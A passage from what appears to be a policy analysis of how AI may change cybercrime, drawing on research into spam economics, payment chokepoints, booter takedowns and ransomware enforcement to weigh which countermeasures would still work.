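People who have to make these decisions seem inclined towards restraint. *Responding to AI-Enabled Cybercrime* (Huang, 2026) describes an October 2025 exercise in Singapore with participants from government, critical infrastructure, private companies and universities. They worked through a series of AI-enabled incidents that began with a breach at one company and spread to essential services.

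The participants in the exercise wanted to establish who had authority to decide before they discussed tools or forensics. They treated naming the attacker as a policy choice with legal and diplomatic consequences, and put containing the damage first. They also worried that attackers might reuse other groups' methods to mislead investigators. Early warning signs alone didn't lead them to bring in more decision-makers and outside organisations. They waited until the evidence accumulated or the damage spread beyond one organisation.

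Participants thought AI would make that wait riskier, because an attack could grow before they were confident enough to act. Huang gives no measurements, but Healey (2026), in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, reports that the fastest quarter of attackers in 2025 removed data within 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. Punishment can be slower, though, since a government can disconnect a server within the hour and take a year to decide whom to blame. Huang recommends separating the technical investigation from the decision to accuse, and letting organisations share information early without triggering a public announcement.

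### Why attribution may be good enough for states

Taking a year to investigate can help a great deal because it allows time to gather more independent evidence. With 20 equally likely suspects, one piece of evidence that is nine times as likely if X is guilty as if X is innocent leaves only a 32% chance that X is guilty. Two independent pieces of that strength raise the figure to 81%, and three raise it to 97%. An intelligence agency can find such evidence by intercepting messages or recruiting informants, and a false flag in the code would not necessarily affect what it learns from them. Egloff calls attribution a tedious process, but a state that has lost something important can take the time to do it.

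The scholar Jon Lindsay argued for this more optimistic view in 2015. Attacks on valuable targets tend to be complicated, which gives attackers more chances to expose themselves, and victims have more reason to investigate them. According to Edwards and colleagues, he concluded that deterrence works for high-value targets, while defence is a better investment for low-value ones. In his 2025 book, *Age of Deception*, Lindsay adds that AI is unlikely to change this pattern because technology didn't create it.

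In his review of the book, Healey accepts Lindsay's conclusions about high-end operations against well-defended targets but objects that Lindsay neglects non-state incidents, which make up the vast majority of cases. Ransomware gangs extorted $602 million in 2021, when there were about 1,800 victims. No intelligence agency will recruit an informant for each ransomware attack, let alone for each fake invoice. Lindsay's argument therefore fits state-backed spies and saboteurs, and perhaps the largest criminal gangs, much better than it fits the many small offenders whom AI has made more capable.

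A government that won't reveal its sources may struggle to persuade allies or a court that it has identified the attacker. Many security experts doubted that North Korea had hacked Sony until more evidence came out. But the government can still deter attackers who believe it knows who they are. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds that a defender with imperfect attribution can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling its ability to retaliate.

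Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, goes further and argues that a state can punish an attacker without identifying it. An attacker trying to force a policy change has to reveal what it wants, so the victim can retaliate against that interest. If an unknown NATO country attacked Russia, for example, Russia could retaliate against something that every NATO member values. Blagden admits that this could harm innocent states and civilians and lead to unstable escalation. It would also give a rival of the group a reason to stage an attack that appears to come from one of its members. The approach is of little use against an invoice fraudster, who reveals only an interest in money.

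## Spam and the costs that remain when sending is free

An offender who wants only money still has to collect it, and that can be expensive even when each attempt costs almost nothing. The best evidence comes from spam, unsolicited bulk email that advertises goods. Its marginal cost was close to zero long before AI, and computer scientists have measured nearly every step from sending the email to collecting the money.

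Around 2010, a spammer needed a list of addresses, some of which came from the hard drives of infected computers. The spammer sent the emails through a botnet, a network of computers hijacked usually without their owners' knowledge, and the emails had to get past spam filters. Anyone who clicked on a link reached a website, which needed a domain name and a server. If the visitor ordered something, a bank had to process the card payment and a supplier had to post the goods. Most spammers left these last steps to an affiliate programme, a business that ran online shops and paid spammers a commission on the sales they brought in.

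### 28 sales from 350 million emails

To find out how many emails it took to make a sale, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, infiltrated a botnet called Storm. They ran eight computers infected with Storm's software, which relayed instructions from the operators to the machines that sent the spam. The researchers altered the links in those instructions so that people who clicked arrived at a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. It took no payment details, so the researchers counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale. These are the results for 26 days:

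| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | |
| Emails accepted by a mail server | about 82,700,000 | 24% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 1 in 7,900 |
| Visits to the purchase page | 28 | 1 in 376 |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million addresses. Filters explain much of this low rate. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about one pharmacy email in 15,000 into the inbox and Hotmail let in none. A widely used list of spam sources included 81% of the sending machines, most of them before the researchers first saw them active. Those listed later were typically added within 90 minutes.

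The 28 orders would have brought in $2,732, or just under $100 each. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 to send a million emails. At a 50% commission, someone who hired them would earn about $49 per order and would need two orders per million emails to cover the price. The Storm campaign got one order per 12 million emails. At the going rate, it would have cost more than $25,000 to send and earned less than $1,400 in commission.

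Kanich and colleagues concluded that a paying customer would have profited only if the price of sending had been about 20 times lower, or roughly $4 per million messages. They suspect that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and had to pay for little more than two or three good programmers. The researchers' computers relayed instructions for only about 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole campaign may have taken in $7,000 a day.

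Each email cost less than a hundredth of a cent to send, which was still too much because it brought in less than a thousandth of a cent. With twenty times as many orders, even spam sent through a rented botnet would have been profitable. These figures are shaky, since they come from one botnet and 28 people who might not have gone on to pay. But they suggest that AI would help a spammer more by getting more recipients to order than by making emails cheaper to send.

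### The harm compared with the takings

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants took in about $200 million worldwide. By these estimates, spam did roughly $100 of harm for every dollar it earned.

Much of the $20 billion is the value of people's time, which is hard to measure. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* objects to the assumption that each unwanted email takes five seconds to deal with. If it takes one second, the cost to users drops from $14 billion to $2.8 billion. Adding the $6.5 billion that Rao and Reiley allow for anti-spam technology gives $9.3 billion, which is still about 46 times what spammers earned.

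By either estimate, ending spam for $1 billion a year would have been a bargain, even though that is five times the spammers' revenue. Fines could not have paid for the damage, because the spammers' entire revenue was at most about 2% of it. But Rao and Reiley caution that proposals to end spam may wrongly assume that spammers won't adapt.

### Three banks

In late 2010, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the step that spammers would find hardest to replace (*Click Trajectories*). They collected almost a billion spam links over three months and traced many of them to 45 affiliate programmes selling medicines, fake luxury goods and software. They then attempted 120 purchases. Banks authorised 76, and the researchers' card issuer told them which bank had acted for the seller each time.

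Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods, weighted by the volume of spam for each. Those banks were a chokepoint, meaning they provided a service that many offenders need and few suppliers provide.

Concentration alone doesn't make a chokepoint. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domain names, but a spammer who lost one could buy another elsewhere. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains why a shop that lost its bank had a much bigger problem. Customers can dispute a card payment months later, and if the shop has disappeared, its bank has to refund them. Banks that accept risky shops therefore commonly hold back 10% of the takings for 90 to 180 days. A shop that takes $1 million a month could have $600,000 held back, and could lose all of it if the bank closes the account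 over a complaint of criminality.

| What the spammer loses | Cost | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand hijacked computers | $5–10 in Asia, about $200 in the West | almost none |
| A domain name | often under $1 | minutes |
| A server | from about $30 a month | almost none |
| A merchant account (for taking card payments) | up to hundreds of thousands of dollars in withheld takings | days or weeks |

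The 95% figure is based on only 76 payments and on the assumption that all of a programme's shops use the same bank, which held with two exceptions among the purchases. The study also left out pornography and gambling. But Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months, and although many programmes changed banks, only one new bank appeared. Few banks seem to have been willing to take such customers.

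### What happened when banks closed the accounts

Brand owners soon had a way to use this weakness. A company could buy a counterfeit of its own product online and send the evidence to the card network. The network then identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines. Visa also tightened its rules in June 2011, for instance by requiring a bank to have $100 million in equity capital before signing up new high-risk online merchants.

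McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years and placed 676 orders, of which 429 went through. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints against more than 25 of the programmes.

The counterfeit software trade suffered most. Until November 2011, four banks handled the payments for 13 software programmes. A large software maker then began complaining systematically. Three of the four banks dropped out of the trade, the programmes spread across 11 others, and many of the researchers' orders failed. McCoy and colleagues describe the result as the "decimation" of counterfeit software sales by credit card. One of the three banks had been caught up in a Baltic banking crisis at about the same time, so the complaints were not the only cause, but the crisis does not explain why sellers had such trouble finding new banks.

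Online pharmacies coped better. Some programmes closed, while others lost orders or turned to riskier ways of taking payment. Six of the biggest had moved from one Azerbaijani bank to another in early 2011, and they used a third bank in the same city for part of that year. Other programmes went to banks in Mauritius, Georgia and China.

Sellers also learned to recognise undercover buyers and turn them away. Over the whole study, 45% of software orders and 32% of pharmacy orders failed, some of them because the seller suspected an investigator. Sellers probably turned away some real customers too.

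McCoy and colleagues attributed the difference between the two trades to how carefully the complainants worked. Shops can find new banks, so somebody has to keep making test purchases and filing complaints. Levchenko and colleagues had suggested a faster method, in which American card issuers would refuse payments to banks on a blacklist. A few undercover purchases could update the list within days, sooner than most shops could open a new account.

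Closing accounts imposes costs on spammers without anyone having to arrest or even identify them. It also partly gets around the problem of safe havens, because the banks needed the card networks more than they needed the spammers, even though selling these goods may have been legal in the banks' countries.

### Charging for each message

Another proposal was to charge postage for email. At a hundredth of a cent per email, someone who sends 50 emails a day would pay less than $2 a year. A spammer would pay $100 per million emails, while the Storm campaign took in less than $8 per million. CircleID (2008) rejected the proposal because most spam comes from hijacked computers, whose owners would get the bill. Charging for the use of AI models has the same weakness when criminals use stolen keys.

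Postage low enough for ordinary users would also fail to stop more profitable messages. MIT's lecture notes *The economics of spam* describe cars in China that pick up the numbers of nearby phones and send them 200,000 text messages a day, for a profit of about $1,600. That is 0.8 cents per message, so a charge of a hundredth of a cent would barely reduce it.

Before accepting an email, the recipient's server could instead require proof that the sender's computer had solved a puzzle, which might take ten seconds of computation. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in 2004 that this wouldn't work either, because spammers use hijacked computers while honest senders have to use their own.

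Rough arithmetic with the Storm figures supports them. A computer that solves one puzzle every ten seconds can send 8,640 emails a day. The researchers received delivery reports from 40,864 hijacked machines, which could together send 353 million emails a day if they ran nonstop. That is more than the pharmacy campaign sent through the researchers' relays in 26 days. But a hospital that emails 100,000 appointment reminders a day would need 12 computers solving puzzles all day.

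The puzzles would work better if mail servers also blocked spamming machines quickly. At $10 per thousand, hijacked computers that last a day would add only about $1.16 to the cost of a million emails. If every mail server blocked them after 90 minutes, each computer would send only 540 emails and the added cost would rise to about $18.50, well above the $4 that the Storm campaign could have afforded. The hospital would still need its 12 computers unless servers excused senders they already trusted from the puzzles.

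### The cost of talking to the wrong people

The pharmacy's website could take an order without anyone's help, but in many frauds somebody has to correspond with the people who reply. The security researcher Cormac Herley pointed out that most people who reply to a fraudulent email never pay, so fraudsters can lose a lot of time on them. He argued that so many scam emails tell an absurd story about a Nigerian fortune because only the most gullible people reply to it, which saves the fraudster from wasting time on everyone else.

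Suppose a fraudster can send a million people either a plausible email or an absurd one, and each victim pays $2,000. Answering a reply costs the fraudster $30 if a person does it and 50 cents if an AI agent does.

| Email | Replies | Victims who pay | Profit with a person answering | Profit with an AI agent answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | −$10,000 | $19,500 |
| Absurd | 100 | 8 | $13,000 | $15,950 |

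Only the absurd email makes money when a person answers replies, but the plausible email is the better choice when an AI agent answers them. If real costs are similar to these, AI should make fraudulent emails more believable even if it doesn't improve the writing, because fraudsters will no longer need to put sceptical people off.

AI assistance also weakens a possible defence, which is to send fraudsters large numbers of false replies. Digitopoly describes a proposal to Yahoo and Google that they answer spam automatically and fill in the fraudsters' forms with false details, so that the real victims would be hard to find. The reply was that US law would apparently treat this as an attack by an American company. In the example above, a thousand false replies would cost a human fraudster $30,000 but an AI-assisted one only $500. False replies could still be useful if they got as far as the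 payment instructions, because a bank could then freeze the account.

AI doesn't create more people to defraud. If a hundred fraudsters send fake invoices to the same bookkeepers, the bookkeepers have more reason to be suspicious, and each fraudster's chance of success probably falls.

### What AI-assisted criminals still have to buy

*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, describes online criminals as buying the parts of their crimes from specialists. AI can replace some of those specialists, such as translators and programmers, but it can't supply a bank account.

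#### Getting the money out

The invoice fraudster needs an account to receive the stolen money. This is a weaker chokepoint than the spammers' merchant accounts because any ordinary bank account will do. The account also only has to last until the fraudster empties it, whereas a pharmacy advertised by spam had to keep its bank satisfied for months.

Fraud is also much more profitable per message. If one fake invoice in 10,000 succeeds and brings in $20,000, about the average loss in complaints to the FBI in 2025, each email brings in an average of $2. The pharmacy emails brought in less than a thousandth of a cent each. An extra cost of $10 per million emails would have exceeded the Storm campaign's revenue per million, but it would make no difference to the fraudster.

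Banks would do better to stop the money than to add to the fraudster's costs. Each paid invoice costs the fraudster $500 in emails. If accounts are free, banks would have to stop 97.5% of the payments before the fraud lost money. If each account costs $500 and can be used only once, they would have to stop 95%. These very high figures suggest that blocking payments would reduce this kind of fraud without making it unprofitable.

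#### Identities, servers and trust

Fraudsters and propagandists also need accounts that look like real people's. Google (2015) studied how criminals registered its accounts in bulk and raised their black-market price by 30–40%. This shows that a company can make accounts more expensive, but not by enough to stop someone who earns a lot from each one. If an account costs ten cents, the price of a thousand would rise from $100 to at most $140.

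Servers are an even less promising target. One hosting business that catered to criminals rented servers from hundreds of legitimate companies, so no single supplier could have shut it down by refusing to rent to it. But its profit margins were so thin that a small increase in costs might have closed it.

Of the inputs a spammer needs, the victim's trust is the one AI is most likely to make easier to obtain. Of the people who reached the fake pharmacy, 375 out of 376 left without trying to buy anything. An AI agent that answers their questions might persuade more of them. But better writing doesn't help a fraudster when a bookkeeper checks an email by calling the supplier on a known phone number.

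### Payments outside the banks and crimes without a sale

Cryptocurrency lets criminals take payments without a bank, but whether that makes the lesson of the spam studies obsolete depends on who is paying. A pharmacy needed a payment method its customers already used, because they could shop elsewhere. A ransomware victim will learn to buy Bitcoin if that is the only way to recover the files.

*Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) found evidence that customers may not follow a seller to a new payment method, even when they want what it sells. The paper studied the leaked database of vDOS, a booter. Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline with junk traffic. After researchers and police disrupted booters' use of PayPal, vDOS switched to Bitcoin, but customers who had paid by conventional means were unlikely to switch with it.

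The data end in July 2016, and paying with cryptocurrency has become easier since then, so a booter might lose fewer customers to the same disruption today. Fraud victims fall between these cases. They aren't under duress, but a fraudster who has won their trust can talk them through an unfamiliar payment, and an AI agent can do that with thousands of people at once.

Spies and saboteurs don't need to sell anything. A government pays its hackers' salaries and receives the stolen documents directly, so there is no card payment for a bank to refuse. Closing merchant accounts would not have slowed GTG-1002, the group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Such groups still need servers and access to a capable model, but they can keep paying for them even if their attacks earn nothing.

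Propaganda doesn't always have to make money, since a state can run fake accounts at a loss for years. But the French advertising agency behind some 70 fake news sites apparently worked for paying customers, and an agency that loses its bank account may have as much trouble replacing it as an online pharmacy did.

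## Police action against attack-for-hire services and ransomware

Booters, or attack-for-hire services, made denial-of-service attacks cheap and easy to launch, as AI is now doing for other crimes. About $20 buys a month of unlimited attacks, so each extra attack is free, and the customer needs no technical skill. An attack usually lasts five to ten minutes and can cut off a home internet connection or a small website. Most customers use booters to knock opponents out of online games, though a few use them for extortion. Police have acted against this market several times, on known dates, while researchers were counting attacks every week, so it offers unusually good evidence of what enforcement can achieve when each extra attack is free.

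### Counting attacks

Many booters bounce their traffic off badly configured computers. A small request with a forged return address makes such a computer send a much larger reply to the victim. Researchers run decoy computers that appear open to this abuse but don't flood anyone, and use them to record whom the booters attack and when. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) uses five years of these records. Leaked logs from three prominent booters suggest that over 70% of their attacks were of this kind. The decoys miss other kinds of attack, and they record some attacks unrelated to booters.

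Most booters also display a running total of their attacks to impress customers. Some exaggerate, and one started counting at 150,000. But Collier and colleagues found no sign that the busiest booters invented their weekly figures, which dropped sharply at the same times as the decoys' counts. A third source of data became available in 2022, when police redirected visitors from seized booter sites to a warning page hosted by researchers, who could then count them.

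To estimate the effect of a police operation, researchers compare the attacks they observe with the number they would have expected from past growth and the time of year. In simplified form, their model is

log(expected attacks in week t) = a + b·t + season + g·D

where b is the weekly growth rate and D is 1 while the operation seems to have an effect and 0 otherwise. For an FBI operation in December 2018, g was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.68, attacks were 32% lower than expected. The market was growing by about 1% a week, so the operation temporarily returned it to its size some nine months earlier.

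Collier and colleagues had no control group. They looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend and then found that five of those periods matched known events, so anything else that happened at the same time could have caused the drops.

### Court cases, seizures and a phone call

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
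| Sentencing of a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai botnet, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The owner of HackForums, the large English-language forum where booters advertised, closed its booter section after a phone call from an FBI agent. This result took the fewest police resources of any in the table. The closure may not explain all of it, because police in more than a dozen countries arrested 34 booter users and cautioned 101 during the same 13 weeks, and the model can't separate the two effects.

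Collier and colleagues conclude that publicised court cases have no consistent effect on attacks. Two sentencings preceded a fall in attacks, but several others didn't. A British operator's two-year sentence in April 2017 made no measurable difference, while a suspended sentence in the vDOS case preceded a 24% fall. This fits the general finding that the severity of punishment deters less than its certainty, although many customers may not have heard about the longer sentence.

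When police arrest one seller, customers can go to another. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, therefore favour targeting the infrastructure that many sellers share. The FBI's 2018 operation closed two of the three largest attack-for-hire services, known as booters, at once. The third ended up with about 60% of the market, and attacks started growing again in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

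Enforcement can also provoke offenders. After Dutch police led the action against Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, presumably in revenge. Customers of other booters could retaliate this way at no extra cost. If police close a criminal AI service, its customers will probably have similar means to retaliate.

### Warnings beside the search results

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts aimed at young people in Britain who searched for booters. The adverts told them that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. During 2017, attacks on British targets had grown about 60% as fast as attacks on American ones. While the adverts ran, growth sped up in America and stopped in Britain.

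The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. The vDOS sentencing, also in Britain, came in the same month as the first adverts, but its apparent effect lasted three weeks, while the flat period lasted about six months. The comparison assumes that British customers mostly attack British targets, which is plausible for gamers because they tend to play people nearby.

The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term results, according to Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*. An advert reaches people just as they are deciding whether to offend, but new teenagers start searching for attack-for-hire services every month, so police have to keep paying for adverts, which they could easily afford at this price.

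The adverts probably worked because many customers wrongly thought that booters were legal, or that nobody enforced the law. Some customers of AI crime tools advertised openly to beginners make the same mistake, and warnings could deter them. Warnings are less likely to deter an experienced invoice fraudster, who already knows that fraud is a crime and doesn't need to search for a supplier every month.

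### Forty-eight booters closed in a day

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. American prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 took 13 more domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December.

Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back, in a median of 42 hours. A new domain costs little, and operators got faster with practice. The nine booters that police targeted twice typically needed an hour to get a new domain working the second time.

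Traffic to the new sites was 80–90% lower than to the old ones, even though most had nearly the same name and appearance. But the number of attacks recovered. The table shows the first wave's effect in four sets of data. The last column is calculated from the regression coefficients that Vu and colleagues published.

| Source | Attacks per week before | Attacks per week after | Fall, allowing for trend and season |
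|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout (a security company), attack types that booters favour | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own counters | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

Vu and colleagues summarise the fall as 20–40%. The booters claimed about a thousand times as many attacks as either set of decoys recorded, so the booters' counters are better for spotting changes than for measuring the market's size.

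The fall in attacks lasted six weeks at most, and the police may not have caused all of it. Attacks often dip around Christmas, and two of the datasets show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. The second wave of takedowns had no clear effect in any of the datasets.

If the seized booters lost most of their visitors while attacks recovered, their customers must have gone elsewhere or been replaced by new customers. The two biggest booters, which accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves. They didn't absorb the closed booters' customers, and most of the recovery came from small new services. Attacks were therefore displaced to other services, though this took longer than moving a website did. About three-quarters of the internet addresses that connected to the seized sites connected to only one of them, which suggests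 that many customers didn't know where else to go.

Police action does seem to have deterred some sellers. Twenty-three booters never came back, and a few operators either wrote that the income had become too risky or started looking for programming work. The second wave may have had so little effect because the people who were easy to discourage had already left.

#### Fake booters

The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters, which let people register and then told them the site belonged to the police. *Taking Down Booters*, a post by the Cambridge researchers on the Light Blue Touchpaper blog, argues that such sites deter people because any new booter might be another trap. The fake sites attracted about 7,000 visits in two months, most of them within roughly a week. HackForums posts from this period show more fear of arrest than posts from five years earlier, but attacks recovered,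 which suggests that this fear didn't stop enough people.

Distrust could do more damage to sellers of criminal AI services than to sellers of booters. A booter's customer can test the service in a minute by attacking their own connection, but unskilled buyers who can't judge an AI tool's malicious code have little chance of recognising that its seller is a police officer. Users of AI services also have to type in what they want to do and to whom, so a fake or seized service could give police a list of planned crimes.

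An AI seller could replace a seized website as quickly as a booter can, so the effect of a takedown depends more on whether the seller relies on an outside supplier. Booters often resell one another's capacity, and ten of them handled 97% of the automated requests for attacks that reached the seized domains, so closing a few large suppliers can disable many small booters. A seller who resells access to a closed AI model also depends on a supplier, but one who has adapted an open-weight model doesn't, and customers with a copy of that model no longer need the seller. Takedowns should therefore work much better against rented AI services than against tools that run on the customer's own computer.

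### Emails to 75,000 suspected customers

In April 2026 police in 21 countries directly targeted customers of attack-for-hire services. They sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters, seized 53 domains and made four arrests, as The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) reports. They got the addresses from databases of more than three million user accounts, obtained in earlier seizures. Police also bought more search adverts, had over 100 links removed from search results and posted warnings on the blockchains that customers use to pay.

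These customers are easier to identify than most hackers. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites in 2022 and 2023 came through public proxies, which hide the visitor's IP address. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so police can warn far more people than they could arrest. But the 75,000 warning emails equal only 2.5% of the three million accounts. Even though some people have several accounts, most customers have probably never received a warning.

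Nobody appears to have measured whether those who did receive one stopped. The available figures on attacks in general are contradictory:

- Cloudflare (2026), a company that shields websites from attacks, reports that attack traffic peaked in April and then declined, "a possible reflection" of the police operation. In the same quarter, though, one type of bounced attack increased almost sevenfold.
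- From July to September, Cloudflare (2026) blocked about 8,226 attacks an hour on its network, up from 5,343 in the first half of the year.
- Short attacks of modest size, the kind that booters sell, rose by 208% in that quarter, while the largest attacks fell by almost 69%, according to the Dutch article *Aantal kleine DDoS-aanvallen stijgt, grote aanvallen nemen af* (2026). Cloudflare thinks the fall may be due to police action against four large botnets.
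- Link11, another security company, counted 42% fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026, though the attacks were more intense, as Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reports.

These counts include attacks by states and political activists during a war with Iran, so they are little help in judging how teenagers with a booter subscription behaved. If the warnings deterred anyone, the effect was too small to stop small attacks from multiplying by autumn. Police could test the warnings cheaply by sending them to a random half of the next batch of customers, then checking databases seized later to see which half bought more attacks.

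A decade of enforcement does not seem to have made attacks expensive. Collier and colleagues gave $10–20 as a typical monthly price in 2019. Six booters that police closed in May 2025 sold attacks for as little as €10, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. NightmareStresser lost a domain in 2022 but stayed in business until American authorities seized it in September 2026, by which time it had more than 550,000 users (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*).

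### LockBit and its partners

Booter customers usually launch attacks for fun, whereas a ransomware gang can make millions of dollars from one victim. Many gang members live in Russia, which doesn't extradite its citizens, so police have increasingly targeted the gangs' business instead of relying on arrests.

LockBit, the most active ransomware group of its time, leased its software to partners and took about 20% of each ransom. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and police from several other countries took control of its systems. They seized 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and obtained keys that victims could use to unlock their files. They then published information about LockBit on the website where it had published stolen data. They also left a message for partners who logged in, saying that the police had their details. In May the United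 States, Britain and Australia named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as the group's leader and imposed sanctions on him.

Vu and colleagues note that LockBit was back online within a week, but like the booters, it was slower to regain customers. The National Crime Agency said LockBit's active partners fell from 194 to 69 and its monthly attacks in Britain fell by 73%. The agency was judging its own operation, but Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, also estimated that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024.

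Police damaged the trust that LockBit needed from its partners and victims. Partners learned that it could not protect their identities, and victims found out that it had kept stolen data after taking money to delete it. Many partners moved to other groups rather than giving up crime, and a new group called RansomHub soon became one of the largest.

An earlier operation had a worse side effect. The FBI disrupted the ALPHV group in December 2023, and its administrator responded by lifting the group's ban on attacking hospitals. Two months later, one of its partners attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system. The company paid $22 million, and ALPHV's administrators disappeared with the partner's share. Stigler's marginal deterrence helps explain why the administrator lifted the ban, since a gang that already expects the police to pursue it as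 hard as they can has less reason to spare hospitals. The theft probably helped the police by giving other partners a reason to distrust every gang.

Police could take the same action against criminals who imitate AI companies by leasing hacking agents to partners. The developer would have to divide the proceeds, keep accounts and perhaps store records of each attack, and police could seize the money and the records. But AI could also make such police operations less useful by letting one person do the work of a team, because a lone offender with a private copy of a model has no partners to betray.

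#### Suppliers to the gangs

Police have also targeted those who supply other criminals with malware and access, in a series of actions called Operation Endgame. In May 2025 they took down more than 300 servers, obtained 20 arrest warrants and seized over €3 million in cryptocurrency, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). *Opération Endgame* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that a further action in June 2026 froze €41 million and recovered 27 million stolen login credentials.

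AI agents still need some things from other criminals, including stolen logins. Victims can make these logins useless by changing their passwords, so police who recover them could hurt AI-assisted attackers as much as traditional ones, provided that the victims hear about it quickly.

### Why ransom payments fell

Chainalysis estimates that ransomware victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023, $892 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. The company revises these figures upwards as it identifies more of the gangs' accounts. Its estimate for 2021, for example, rose from $602 million to $983 million. The decline since 2023 could have several causes, which would leave different signs:

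| Cause | What it should look like |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fewer attacks overall |
| Displacement | Fewer attacks by the disrupted group, more by others |
| Distrust | Partners leave the group, and victims doubt its promises |
| Better backups | Fewer victims pay, whichever group attacked them |

General deterrence fits the evidence worst, because the number of victims that ransomware gangs named on their websites rose by about half in 2025. If total payments fell by 8% while named victims rose by 50%, average takings per named victim fell by almost 40%. Gangs name some victims falsely, but there is no sign that they were attacking less.

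The main change is that far fewer victims pay. Coveware, a company that negotiates with gangs for victims, reported that the share of its cases ending in payment fell from 85% at the start of 2019 to 29% at the end of 2023, 25% at the end of 2024 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Most of the decline came before the LockBit operation, so the operation can't be the main cause. Better backups are a more likely explanation, because a company that can restore its own files has less reason to pay. Coveware's clients aren't typical of all victims, but only a very large change in its clientele could produce such a decline.

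Backups don't help against a threat to publish stolen data, but distrust can. LockBit's broken promises gave victims a good reason not to pay for silence. The evidence therefore suggests that attackers were displaced, while backups and distrust reduced what each attack earns. Even if AI helps gangs attack more companies, it can't make their promises more believable.

#### Sanctions that reach the victim

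Sanctions on a gang mainly affect the people who might pay it. The US Treasury warned in 2020 and 2021 that victims who pay a sanctioned group can be liable even if they didn't know who the group was. Promptly reporting the attack to the police counts in the victim's favour. Insurers and professional negotiators have more to lose than the victim from breaking sanctions, so they check carefully who is being paid and may refuse to help with a payment.

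A gang can respond by changing its name. The United States imposed sanctions on the Russian group Evil Corp in December 2019, and the group then released its ransomware under a series of new names. Members later used LockBit's software, which made their attacks look like those of any other LockBit partner. This is displacement again, but it has drawbacks for the gang. A gang with a new name has no record of restoring files after payment, and using LockBit's software meant giving LockBit a share of the ransom.

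Sanctions would work less well against the seller of a criminal AI service than against a ransomware group. The threat of a fine discourages ransomware victims from paying a sanctioned group because most victims are law-abiding organisations with lawyers. It would have less effect on the AI seller's customers, who are criminals already breaking more serious laws. Sanctions could still discourage legitimate hosting companies and cryptocurrency exchanges from serving the seller.

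#### Banning payment

North Carolina and Florida prohibit public bodies from paying ransoms. In July 2025 the British government said it would go ahead with a similar ban for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy and water companies. Supporters of a ban argue that each payment helps the victim but finances attacks on others. If a gang knew that no hospital could pay, it would have no financial reason to attack one.

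The main objection to banning ransom payments is that a hospital may be unable to treat patients until it recovers its files. Victims might also pay secretly, which would deprive the police of evidence, and gangs might switch to private companies that are still allowed to pay. North Carolina and Florida ban public bodies from paying, but nobody appears to have shown that attacks on public bodies there fell relative to those in other states.

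The cheaper attacks become, the more payments a ban on ransom payments has to stop to make them unprofitable. Suppose an attack costs a gang $10,000 and each ransom is $400,000. The gang breaks even if 2.5% of its victims pay. If 23% pay now, a ban would have to stop about 89% of those payments to make attacks unprofitable. If AI cuts the cost of an attack to $1,000, the gang breaks even if 0.25% of its victims pay, and the ban would have to stop about 99% of payments.

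A less effective ban would still shrink the gangs' income, leaving them less money for stolen logins and new staff, but it wouldn't give them a reason to stop. Backups are limited as a deterrent in the same way, but unlike a ban, they leave the victim with working files.

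## Indictments and sanctions against state-backed hackers

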